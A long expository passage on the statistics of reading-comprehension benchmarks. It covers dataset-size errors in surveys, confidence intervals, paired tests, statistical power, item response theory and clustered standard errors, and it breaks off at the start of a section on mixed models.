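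**Subjects.** ProPara is a dataset of short paragraphs about processes such as photosynthesis and erosion. To build it, Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, wrote 200 prompts, such as "What happens during photosynthesis?", and asked five crowdworkers to write a paragraph on each. They discarded paragraphs of four sentences or fewer, which left 488 paragraphs on 183 processes. They then split the dataset by prompt, the strictest rule among these examples. If they had split it by paragraph, a system could have been trained on one person's description of photosynthesis and tested on another's.

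### Counting errors in survey tables

Zeng and colleagues published separate tables of question counts and text counts, and named the text unit for each dataset. In at least three rows, a number belongs to a different unit or dataset.

One of them is the row for NewsQA, which lists 1,010,916 documents. Trischler and colleagues report 12,744 articles, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models that includes NewsQA, gives the same number. The survey's figure is exactly the number of questions in MS MARCO, and its counts of 909,824 documents for training and 50,546 each for development and testing are 90%, 5% and 5% of that number. It seems that MS MARCO's question count ended up in the NewsQA row and the surveyors then applied NewsQA's split to it. Another survey, *Question Answering Survey* (2021), has the correct numbers for both datasets.

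Dividing the number of questions by the number of texts shows the mistake. By the survey's figures, NewsQA would have about 6,000 test questions for 50,546 test documents, or one question for every eight articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions about specific articles, so it is impossible for most articles to have none.

The row for ProPara lists 488 questions, with 391 for training, 54 for development and 43 for testing, but Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report 488 as the number of paragraphs. The questions ask whether, when and where each substance or object in a process is created, destroyed or moved, so one paragraph can have many questions. *What Happened?* (2018) used an earlier version of ProPara with 382 paragraphs. The half used for testing had 3,562 questions, or about 19 per paragraph.

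ShARC has a similar problem. In this dataset, a system may need to ask follow-up questions about government rules before it can answer. Zeng and colleagues list 948 questions and 32,436 "utterances", while Dzendzik and colleagues list 32,000 questions. *Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* (2021) describes 948 dialogue trees, which are branching sets of possible conversations, so Zeng and colleagues' question count appears to be the number of trees.

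Because of these errors, Zeng and colleagues name ProPara as the smallest dataset in their survey. Without the incorrect counts for ProPara and ShARC, the smallest is MCTest's mc160, with 640 questions.

Bajaj and colleagues compare MS MARCO with seven other datasets by number of documents, but the units differ. The figures are 536 articles for SQuAD, 28,000 passages for RACE, 1,572 stories for NarrativeQA and 14 million sentences for ARC. RACE therefore seems to have 52 times as many texts as SQuAD. A RACE passage is closest to a SQuAD paragraph, and SQuAD has 23,215 paragraphs to RACE's 27,933 passages. Sun and colleagues also list 536 source documents for SQuAD and 27,933 for RACE.

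SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with Google search results, has 6.9 million passages in the comparison by Bajaj and colleagues and 140,461 in the survey by Zeng and colleagues. Bajaj and colleagues count every search snippet, about 49 per question. Zeng and colleagues seem to treat all the snippets for a question as one passage, since their count equals the dataset's number of questions. Both counts are defensible, but both tables call the unit a "passage".

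Other discrepancies are probably slips. Bajaj and colleagues describe ReCoRD as having 12,000 pairs of questions and passages, but Zeng and colleagues list 120,730 questions and Dzendzik and colleagues 121,000, so the 12,000 is probably missing a zero. The paper that introduced QuAC reports totals of 98,407 questions and 8,854 sections, but its three splits add up to 98,275 and 8,845. These differences are too small to matter for most purposes and don't change the size of the test set.

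A total can also come from a different version of the dataset than the portions listed beside it. For example, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives the total number of questions in NewsQA, but the portions it lists include only questions with an agreed answer.

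## How the number of test questions limits what a score can show

The number of test questions largely determines how precisely a score estimates generalized accuracy. The calculations in this section assume that the questions are independent. In most reading-comprehension benchmarks, however, several questions share a text, which usually makes the real uncertainty larger than the figures below.

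### The standard error of a score

Suppose a system has a generalized accuracy of p, so that it would answer a share p of all similar questions correctly. Its result on one randomly chosen question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average result is p. The variance, or average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers out of n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and p, is the square root of what remains:

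SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so researchers use the measured score in its place. If n is large, the scores from repeated samples of questions form a bell curve around p (the central limit theorem), and about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of it. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured score plus or minus 1.96 × SE.

For a system that scores 80% on the 240 test questions of MCTest's smaller set, mc160, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 240) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74.9% to 85.1%. The table repeats the calculation for four larger test sets at the same score.

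| Test set | Questions | Share of dataset | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, mc160 | 240 | 37.5% | 2.58 points | ±5.1 points |
| MCTest, mc500 | 600 | 30.0% | 1.63 points | ±3.2 points |
| CNN | 3,198 | 0.8% | 0.71 points | ±1.4 points |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 9,533 | 8.9% | 0.41 points | ±0.8 points |
| Daily Mail | 53,182 | 5.3% | 0.17 points | ±0.3 points |

The formula for the interval uses the number of test questions, not their share of the dataset. MCTest's smaller set puts seven times as large a share of its questions in the test split as the Daily Mail dataset does, but its interval is 15 times as wide because it has fewer test questions.

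The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated that at a true accuracy of 80%, a test needs 245 cases for an interval of ±5 points and 983 for one of ±2.5 points.

The interval also depends on the score. On 240 questions, it is ±6.3 points for a system that scores 50% and ±2.8 points for one that scores 95%.

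For measures that give partial credit, such as F1, Miller replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the scores on individual questions. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 have the largest variance when each is exactly 0 or 1, so the right-or-wrong formula makes an F1 interval too wide. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used that formula for all its scores, including F1.

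If a language model's answers vary from run to run, averaging several answers to each question makes its score more precise. Miller calculates the gain when the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, four answers halve the variance of the score, the same reduction as doubling the number of questions. Unlimited answers would cut the variance by two thirds, the same as tripling the number of questions.

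### Intervals for small test sets

The usual interval is unreliable when a test is short or a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a system answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the score has no uncertainty. If it gets 28 right, the interval runs from 84.4% to an impossible 102.3%.

Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both results. It includes every possible true accuracy p for which the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the score. For a score s on n questions, solving that condition gives

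centre = (number correct + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(n × s(1 − s) + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

Wilson's interval is centred on the score the system would have with about four extra questions, half of them answered correctly. The interval runs from 78.7% to 98.2% for 28 correct answers out of 30, and from 88.6% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

Three recent simulation studies compared such intervals by their coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have about 95% coverage.

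Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for systems whose true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of samples, so it missed about once in 13 samples instead of once in 20.

Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases with true accuracies from 50% to 95%. With high accuracies and fewer than 50 cases, the coverage of the usual confidence interval was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Wilson's interval did much better, as did the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the usual formula.

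Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested samples of 15 to 100 items with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Average coverage was 95.3% for Wilson's interval and 82.6% for the usual interval. With 15 items the figures were 95.6% and 69.1%, and with 100 items they were 94.6% and 91.3%. Part of the gap comes from including pass rates close to 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 15 has no passes 74% of the time, and the usual interval then has zero width.

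The extremes don't explain all of it, though. Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' results on larger benchmarks and treated the full-benchmark score as the true value. The usual interval contained that value 90.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for Wilson's.

Arawjo ran similar tests on scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the F1 score for a single answer. The standard interval for an average contained the true average 91.4% of the time. An interval calculated on the log-odds scale and then converted back contained it 95.1% of the time.

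For the test sets in the table, the choice of interval barely matters. For a score of 80% on MCTest's 240 questions, Wilson's interval is 74.5% to 84.6%, less than a point from the usual one at either end. The choice matters much more when a paper reports a separate score for each category of a benchmark, because a category may contain only a few dozen questions.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

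Most papers report a score in order to compare it with another system's. The obvious method is to combine the two standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This is right if the systems answered different questions, but it overstates the uncertainty if they answered the same ones. Questions that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so part of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out when their scores are compared.

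In the earlier example, systems A and B scored 80% and 76% on the same 100 questions. A alone was right on 10 questions and B alone on 6. The formula for separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 5.9 points for the difference. A paired calculation assigns each question +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise, and the standard error of the average is 4.0 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is then −3.8 to +11.8 points, so the evidence is compatible with B being slightly better.

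McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers. It ignores the questions on which both systems were right or both were wrong. If b is the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right, the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats the difference as significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96. For A and B the result is (10 − 6)² / 16 = 1, far below the threshold.

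An exact calculation is safer than this formula when there are few disagreements. For A and B, it gives the 45% mentioned earlier. Arawjo recommends a version called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 33% here. Both figures are well above 5%.

Researchers disagree about the best interval for a small paired comparison. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad assumption about the systems' accuracies and updates it with the data. Arawjo found that Bonett and Price's simpler method had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items. The Bonett–Price method adds 1 to each of the two disagreement counts and 2 to the number of questions. It gives an interval of −4.2 to +12.0 points for A and B, almost the same as the ordinary paired interval.

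### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A nonsignificant result may mean that two systems are equally good, or that the test had too few questions to show a difference. The power of a test is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers often take 80% as the lowest acceptable power. The smallest true difference that a test can detect with 80% power is its minimum detectable effect.

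*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation to estimate power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. In one example, a new system is truly 2 points better than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of questions. Each question therefore has a 6% chance that only the new system is right and a 4% chance that only the old one is. The simulation draws 500 questions with these probabilities, applies McNemar's test, and repeats the process thousands of times. Only about 25% of the tests detect the improvement.

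Tests that do detect the improvement exaggerate it, because with so few questions only an unusually lucky draw produces a significant result. In this example, the average significant difference is nearly 4 points, about twice the true one. A real improvement can therefore look larger than it is on a short test, especially if authors publish only their significant results. With 2,000 questions, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to about 10%.

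The number of questions needed also depends on how often the systems agree. Card and colleagues calculate that 500 questions would be enough to detect the same 2-point improvement if the systems agreed on 97.5% of questions, because fewer chance disagreements would obscure it.

A short formula gives nearly the same answers as the simulations. If two systems disagree on a share d of n questions, the standard error of their difference is approximately √(d / n), and

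minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of observed differences to exceed it.

Systems A and B disagreed on 16% of questions. At that rate of disagreement, the minimum detectable effect is 7.2 points on MCTest (240 test questions), 5.0 points on LongBench v2 (503 questions), 1.1 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 0.5 points on the Daily Mail test set.

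### The estimate for SQuAD 2.0

Card and colleagues estimated the minimum detectable effect for several language benchmarks as they stood on 6 May 2020. SQuAD 2.0 has 8,862 test questions, and the best system at the time had an exact-match score of 90.7%. To predict how often a new system would agree with it, they fitted a regression to past results from the SQuAD leaderboard. The regression implies agreement on about 96.5% of questions, so d is about 0.035:

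2.8 × √(0.035 / 8,862) ≈ 0.0056

The smallest gap the test could reliably detect was an estimated 0.56 points, or about 50 questions. The top two systems differed by 0.146 points, or about 13 questions, so the test could not reliably tell them apart.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed agreement, and the regression used only 14 data points. Another method, which needs no data on past systems, gave a middle value of 0.91 points, with a range of 0.09 to 1.23. For two systems tested on separate sets of questions, the figure was 1.18 points. For strong systems on SQuAD 2.0, a minimum of half a point to one point is a fair summary.

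Past improvements had been larger, averaging 2.23 points, but that average is probably too high because Card and colleagues counted only significant improvements. Gains also shrink as scores approach 100%, and a second regression predicted that the next improvement would be 0.53 points, just under the detectable minimum.

Smaller test sets did much worse. The table shows three from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. None is a reading-comprehension benchmark, but the same arithmetic applies.

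| Test set | Task | Questions | Best score | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | Recognising paraphrases | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 8,862 | 90.7% | 0.56 points | 2.23 points |

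On WNLI, the best system scored only 5.5 points below perfect, so a new system would have needed an almost perfect score for the test to detect the improvement reliably. Card and colleagues suggested expanding or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

They also examined 57 claims of a new best result on GLUE tasks, from 14 papers. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the differences would have been statistically significant. Both figures are predictions from regressions, because most of the papers had reported no significance test.

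### How many questions a new benchmark needs

The same reasoning can tell a benchmark's makers how many test questions to write. Miller gives the formula

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, V is the variance of the question-by-question differences between two systems, and 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding.

In Miller's example, a system's score on each question is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The scores of both systems spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they have a correlation of 0.5. Miller puts V at 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference takes

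7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions

This led Miller to suggest at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark.

The example has a mistake. Each system's scores have a variance of 1/12, so with a correlation of 0.5, V is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, not 1/9. That means about 727 questions are needed. The figure of 969 is correct for a correlation of one third.

A more important limit of the example is that it assumes a system's score on a given question never changes from run to run. If each system gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, and that answer can change between runs, the extra variance is 1/6 for each system, by Miller's figures. This raises the requirement to between 3,600 and 3,900 questions, depending on the correlation. Repeating each question several times would bring it back down.

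By this standard, the test sets of SQuAD, DROP and NarrativeQA have enough questions to detect a 3-point difference, if those questions are independent. NoCha, with 1,001 pairs of claims, is near the minimum size, and LongBench v2 is below it.

### Choosing a system on a small development set

When a team keeps the version of a system with the best development score out of many, that score tends to be too high, and the error is larger when the development set has fewer questions.

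MCTest's smaller set has 120 development questions. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a system on them, all with a true accuracy of 80% and with independent errors. Each score has a standard error of √(0.16 / 120) = 3.65 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 86.8%, nearly 7 points above its true accuracy. On new questions it will score about 80%, like the others.

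Real versions of a system usually share most of their design and training data, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. This reduces the effect, because a lucky set of questions raises all their scores together. If the scores have a correlation r, the best version's lead over the group is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the versions disagree on 16% of questions, and the winner looks about 4.8 points too good relative to the others. If they disagree on only 4% of questions, the winner looks about 2.4 points too good.

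More development questions help in the same way as more test questions. With SQuAD 1.1's 10,570 development questions, the score of the best of 20 independent versions would be only 0.7 points too high.

Card and colleagues compared 144 systems submitted to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, using the benchmark's 11,873 development questions and its hidden test questions. The score differences between pairs of systems on the development set had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test set. They had first removed one system that scored over 20 points higher on the development set than on the test set, probably because its makers had trained it on the development questions.

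They then checked whether development results could predict significant improvements on the test set. Compared with the previous best system, 19 submissions had improved enough on the development set to give the significance test at least 80% power. Of these, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test set, close to the expected share. Only 3 of the other 124 submissions were.

A large development set is therefore a good guide to which system is better, although the correlation is high partly because the 144 systems vary widely in quality. Two versions whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are much harder to rank.

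The same selection effect can occur on a public test set. If 20 teams with equally good, independent systems report scores on SQuAD 1.1's test set, the top score will be about 0.8 points too high on average, even if every team submits only once.

### Whether fewer, better-chosen questions are enough

All these calculations give each question equal weight. An opposing view from educational testing is that many questions add almost nothing. A question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, can't help rank them. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) makes this argument for language tasks and proposes short tests made of questions chosen for how well they measure ability.

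Item response theory gives a number for how much a question adds. In a common version, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. When skill equals difficulty, P is 50%. The information a question provides about skill is

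a² × P(1 − P)

and the standard error of the skill estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions.

A question that a system has a 50% chance of answering correctly therefore provides 0.25a² of information, and one that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly provides 0.0475a², about a fifth as much. For a system that gets 95% on a benchmark's typical questions, 100 questions that it has a 50% chance on would measure skill as precisely as about 530 typical ones. Doubling a question's discrimination quadruples the information it provides. On this theory, a well-designed short test can measure skill more precisely than a long one.

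Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied this approach to leaderboards in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), with SQuAD as the example. Their model estimates each system's skill and each question's difficulty together. They used it to study how reliable leaderboard rankings are, to decide which new questions were worth annotating, and to find errors in existing annotations.

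Benchmarks with similar numbers of questions can also differ in how well they separate systems. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) analyses the answers of 18 language models on 29 datasets. Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, was among the best at separating the strongest models of the time. Datasets that require a span as the answer, such as SQuAD 2.0, separated strong models from weak ones well. MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, no longer distinguished between strong models, even though its two GLUE test sets have more than 9,700 questions each.

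The 2024 project tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to pick small subsets of existing benchmarks. According to *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), subsets of as few as 100 questions reproduced the rankings from the full benchmarks.

A plain average could not do this for closely matched systems. If two systems disagree on 16% of 100 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points. The method avoids this limit by using the earlier answers of many other systems to estimate how hard each question is. Reproducing a ranking of many systems of very different quality may also be easier than deciding which of the top two is better.

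Even a perfect subset can only recover a system's benchmark accuracy on the full set. If 100 questions from LongBench v2 predicted a system's score on all 503 exactly, the interval for its generalized accuracy would still be ±3.5 points at a score of 80%. The subset saves computing time, which is valuable when each question comes with a long document.

Someone also has to write the full set and run many systems on it before anyone can estimate which questions are the most informative. A benchmark maker who can write only 100 new questions can't select the best 100 out of 5,000. The estimates may go out of date, since questions that separated one year's systems may be easy for all of the next year's.

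*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) tested question selection on benchmarks where language models grade open-ended answers from 0 to 5. In a pilot with 15 systems, choosing the questions whose scores varied most between systems raised the variance due to the systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958. This gain is a rough guide at most, because the pilot was small and its two sets of questions also differed in length. In the main study, selection helped but did no better than the best existing public set, Arena-Hard. Differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores on the selected questions, 19.2% on Arena-Hard, and between 4.1% and 4.5% on two other public sets.

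When Anand compared only ten of the newest systems, the share due to the systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four question sets. A question set that separates a wide range of systems may be of little use for ranking the best ones.

Anand's study also found an error that extra questions can't remove. If one language model grades all the answers, it may favour some systems over others on every question. Adding questions reduces the rest of the error in a comparison, but only adding graders reduces this part. On the MT-Bench benchmark, two graders and 30 questions were as reliable as one grader and 77 questions. A single grader could not reach a slightly higher level of reliability with any number of questions.

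The limit was less severe when the panel of graders included only current models, and it nearly disappeared when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Multiple-choice and exact-match scores don't have this problem, but it could affect reading-comprehension benchmarks with free-form answers, such as NarrativeQA, if a language model grades the answers.

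## Questions that share a text

Ten questions about one passage give less information about a system than ten questions about ten passages. If a system confuses the two teams in a DROP passage about a football game, it may get most of the questions on that passage wrong. In a test with one question per passage, the same confusion would make it get only one question wrong. An unusually easy passage can likewise raise the scores on all ten of its questions. The standard errors in the previous section do not account for this.

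Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster. Ten questions on one passage provide as much information as ten questions on different passages only if a system's result on one gives no clue to its result on the next. If the system always gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, the ten provide only as much information as one. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes.

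### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that measures where a benchmark falls:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions about the same text, and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts every such pair twice, once in each order. A pair increases the sum if the system got both questions right or both wrong, and reduces it if it got only one right.

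Suppose a system answers five questions on each of two passages. It gets all five right on the first and one right on the second, for a score of 60%. A right answer is 0.4 above the average and a wrong answer is 0.6 below it.

- The ordinary variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024, so the ordinary standard error is 15.5 points.
- The first passage has 20 ordered pairs, all with two right answers, which add 20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2.
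- The second passage has 12 ordered pairs with two wrong answers and 8 with one right and one wrong, which add 12 × 0.36 − 8 × 0.24 = 2.4.
- The total of 5.6, divided by n² = 100, is 0.056.
- The clustered variance is 0.024 + 0.056 = 0.08, so the clustered standard error is 28.3 points.

The clustered variance is 3.3 times the ordinary variance, so these ten questions are as informative as about three independent ones. This effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the variance ratio, or 10 / 3.3.

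A shorter calculation gives the same result. It sums the deviations from the average within each passage (+2 for the first and −2 for the second), squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by n²: (4 + 4) / 100 = 0.08.

### Measurements on DROP and RACE

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, calculated both standard errors from the results of the company's models on three tests. Two are reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and the high-school part of RACE (RACE-H). The third, MGSM, has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, so each cluster is the set of translations of one problem. The effective sample size in the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

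| Test set | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many test questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large. Accounting for questions that share a text widens the 95% confidence interval for a DROP score from ±0.9 to ±2.6 points, but for a RACE-H score only from ±0.9 to ±1.0. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

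These errors apply to single scores. To compare two systems, Miller applies the shortcut to the differences between their scores on each question. A hard passage that lowers both scores equally does not affect these differences. Clustering still matters if one system is better on some passages and worse on others, such as better on sports reports and worse on historical accounts. If the differences on DROP clustered as strongly as the scores do, its effective size would be about 1,000 questions, well below the 3,600 or more independent questions needed to detect a 3-point difference with one answer per question.

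### Questions per text and correlation within a text

The ratio of the clustered variance to the ordinary one is the design effect. If every text has m questions, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the scores on two questions about the same text. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Each question contributes its own variance, which is the 1, and shares a fraction ρ of it with each of the m − 1 other questions on its text.

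DROP has 16.4 questions per passage and a design effect of 3.05² = 9.3, which implies a correlation of 0.54 between questions on the same passage. RACE-H has 3.3 questions per passage and a design effect of 1.21, which implies a correlation of 0.09. Giving DROP either RACE-H's number of questions per passage or its correlation would reduce DROP's design effect to about 2.3, so the two factors contribute about equally to the difference between the benchmarks.

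The 0.54 figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes that all passages have the same number of questions. A passage with 40 questions has about twice as many pairs of questions as two passages with 20 each, so uneven numbers also increase the design effect. Miller does not explain why DROP's scores cluster so much more than RACE-H's. A plausible reason is that many DROP questions on a passage require the same list of numbers, so a system that misreads the list will miss several of them.

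The next table gives the effective sample sizes of six test sets at three correlations, calculated with the formula and rounded to two significant figures. RACE-H's correlation is close to 0.1, and DROP's is close to 0.5.

| Test set | Cluster | Questions | Questions per cluster | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Passage | 4,934 | 3.5 | 4,800 | 3,900 | 2,200 |
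| QuAC | Section | 7,353 | 7.3 | 6,900 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| DROP | Passage | 9,622 | 16.4 | 8,300 | 3,800 | 1,100 |
| NarrativeQA | Story | 10,557 | 29.7 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 690 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Article | 9,533 | 207.2 | 3,100 | 440 | 92 |
| Children's Book Test | Book | 10,000 | 2,000 | 480 | 50 | 10 |

A small correlation between questions that share a text lowers the effective question count much more when the cluster is large. At a correlation of 0.01, the effective count falls by about 2% for RACE and by two thirds for SQuAD 1.1.

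As m grows, the effective sample size in this formula approaches a limit, the number of texts divided by ρ. For DROP the limit is 588 / 0.54, or about 1,090, so even thousands more questions on the same passages would increase the effective sample size by only about 5%. Doubling the number of passages, with the same number of questions on each, would double it.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) found the same pattern in simulated tests with 250 clusters. With 8 to 16 questions per cluster, the clustered standard error averaged 1.4 times the ordinary one under weaker correlation and 1.6 times under stronger correlation. With 8 to 24 questions per cluster and a still stronger correlation, it averaged 2.1 times the ordinary one.

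The adjustment can also be small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) tests language models on research ideas, with six comparisons for each of 200 sets of scientific papers. Its intervals come from resampling, or drawing from the data at random many times and measuring how much the result varies. Drawing whole sets of papers instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 draws.

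### Paragraphs within articles

A question can belong to both a paragraph cluster and a larger article cluster. SQuAD 1.1's test questions cover roughly 2,000 paragraphs from 46 articles. Questions on the same paragraph have more in common than questions on different paragraphs of the same article.

Suppose the correlation is 0.1 within a paragraph and 0.01 between paragraphs of the same article, and that each paragraph has five questions. Clustering by paragraph gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. Each question also shares an article with about 202 questions on other paragraphs, which add 202 × 0.01 = 2.0. The full design effect is about 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 2,800, compared with 6,800 when clustering by paragraph alone. Most of the loss comes from the weaker correlation because it applies to many more pairs of questions.

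*Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), describes what happens when clusters are the wrong size. If they are too small, they leave out some of the correlation, so the standard error is too low and tests find differences that don't exist. If they are too large, the formula has to estimate correlations that are really zero, which makes intervals longer than necessary and less reliable, especially if there are few clusters.

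MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb for choosing clusters. One is to use the largest clusters feasible, which they consider dangerous when this leaves only a few. The more cautious rule is to calculate the standard error at each level and report the largest. For SQuAD, that would mean calculating it by paragraph and by article. Researchers can also test statistically whether the larger clusters matter, but they warn that a test can miss real correlation, and anyone who then switches to the smaller clusters will report too small a standard error.

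### Benchmarks with few texts

The clustered formula estimates how much scores vary from text to text, and that estimate is unreliable with only two or five texts. In the example with two passages, suppose the system had answered three of five questions correctly on each. The deviations on each passage would add up to zero, so the clustered standard error would be zero, even though the score comes from only two passages.

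The formula also tends to underestimate the variance when there are few clusters, because it measures each text's deviation from the average of the same texts, which is closer to them than the true average of all texts. With G equally large and strongly correlated clusters, the estimate is on average (G − 1) / G of the true variance. The most widely used version in economics therefore multiplies the variance by about G / (G − 1). This doubles it for two passages, raises it by 25% for the Children's Book Test's five books, and barely changes it for DROP's 588 passages.

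The corrected standard error is itself uncertain, so MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a larger multiplier than 1.96, taken from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters. The multiplier is 2.78 for five books and 2.01 for SQuAD 1.1's 46 articles. This method assumes that clusters are equal in size and that distant questions in a cluster are only weakly dependent. A few very large clusters can make the results unreliable.

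The number of texts needed depends on how much they differ. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. SQuAD 1.1, with 46 articles, and SQuAD 2.0, with 28, are both below it. MacKinnon and colleagues expect the usual methods to work well with 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each. DROP and RACE-H have at least 500 clusters, though RACE-H's are smaller.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests, of up to 100 questions, in which some tasks were harder than others. They found that intervals from the clustered formula also contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one produced intervals that contained it as often as they should at every test size. This method assumes that a system has an overall accuracy and that its accuracy on each task varies around that value. It gives more weight to the combinations of overall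 accuracy and spread that best predict the number of right answers on each task.

### When the texts are not a sample

All these adjustments assume that the texts are a sample from a larger population. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that researchers often adjust only because scores within a group are correlated, which is not a sufficient reason. When the grouping comes from how observations were sampled, rather than from how treatments were assigned, the adjustment is right if the population of interest contains groups missing from the sample.

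They demonstrated this with an artificial population of 10 million people in 100 groups. A treatment helped everyone in half of the groups and harmed everyone in the other half by the same amount, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled 1% of the population, and each sample included people from all 100 groups. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained it every time. If the 100 groups had been a random sample from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been right.

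Which standard error to use depends on the claim and cannot be determined from the scores alone. If a researcher wants only a system's accuracy on DROP itself, the 588 passages are the whole population, so there is no uncertainty from sampling texts. A claim about accuracy on similar passages in general does need a standard error adjusted for questions that share a passage.

A company with 40 product manuals might test a system on a random sample of questions about each one. If it only wants to know how well the system answers questions about those manuals, clustering by manual would overstate the uncertainty, because only the questions are sampled. Most reading-comprehension benchmarks are different, because their makers chose the texts from a much larger supply and researchers use the scores to make claims about reading in general.

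### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the effects of systems, questions and texts together. Keller and colleagues use a type called a generalized linear mixed model in the report NIST AI 800-3. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

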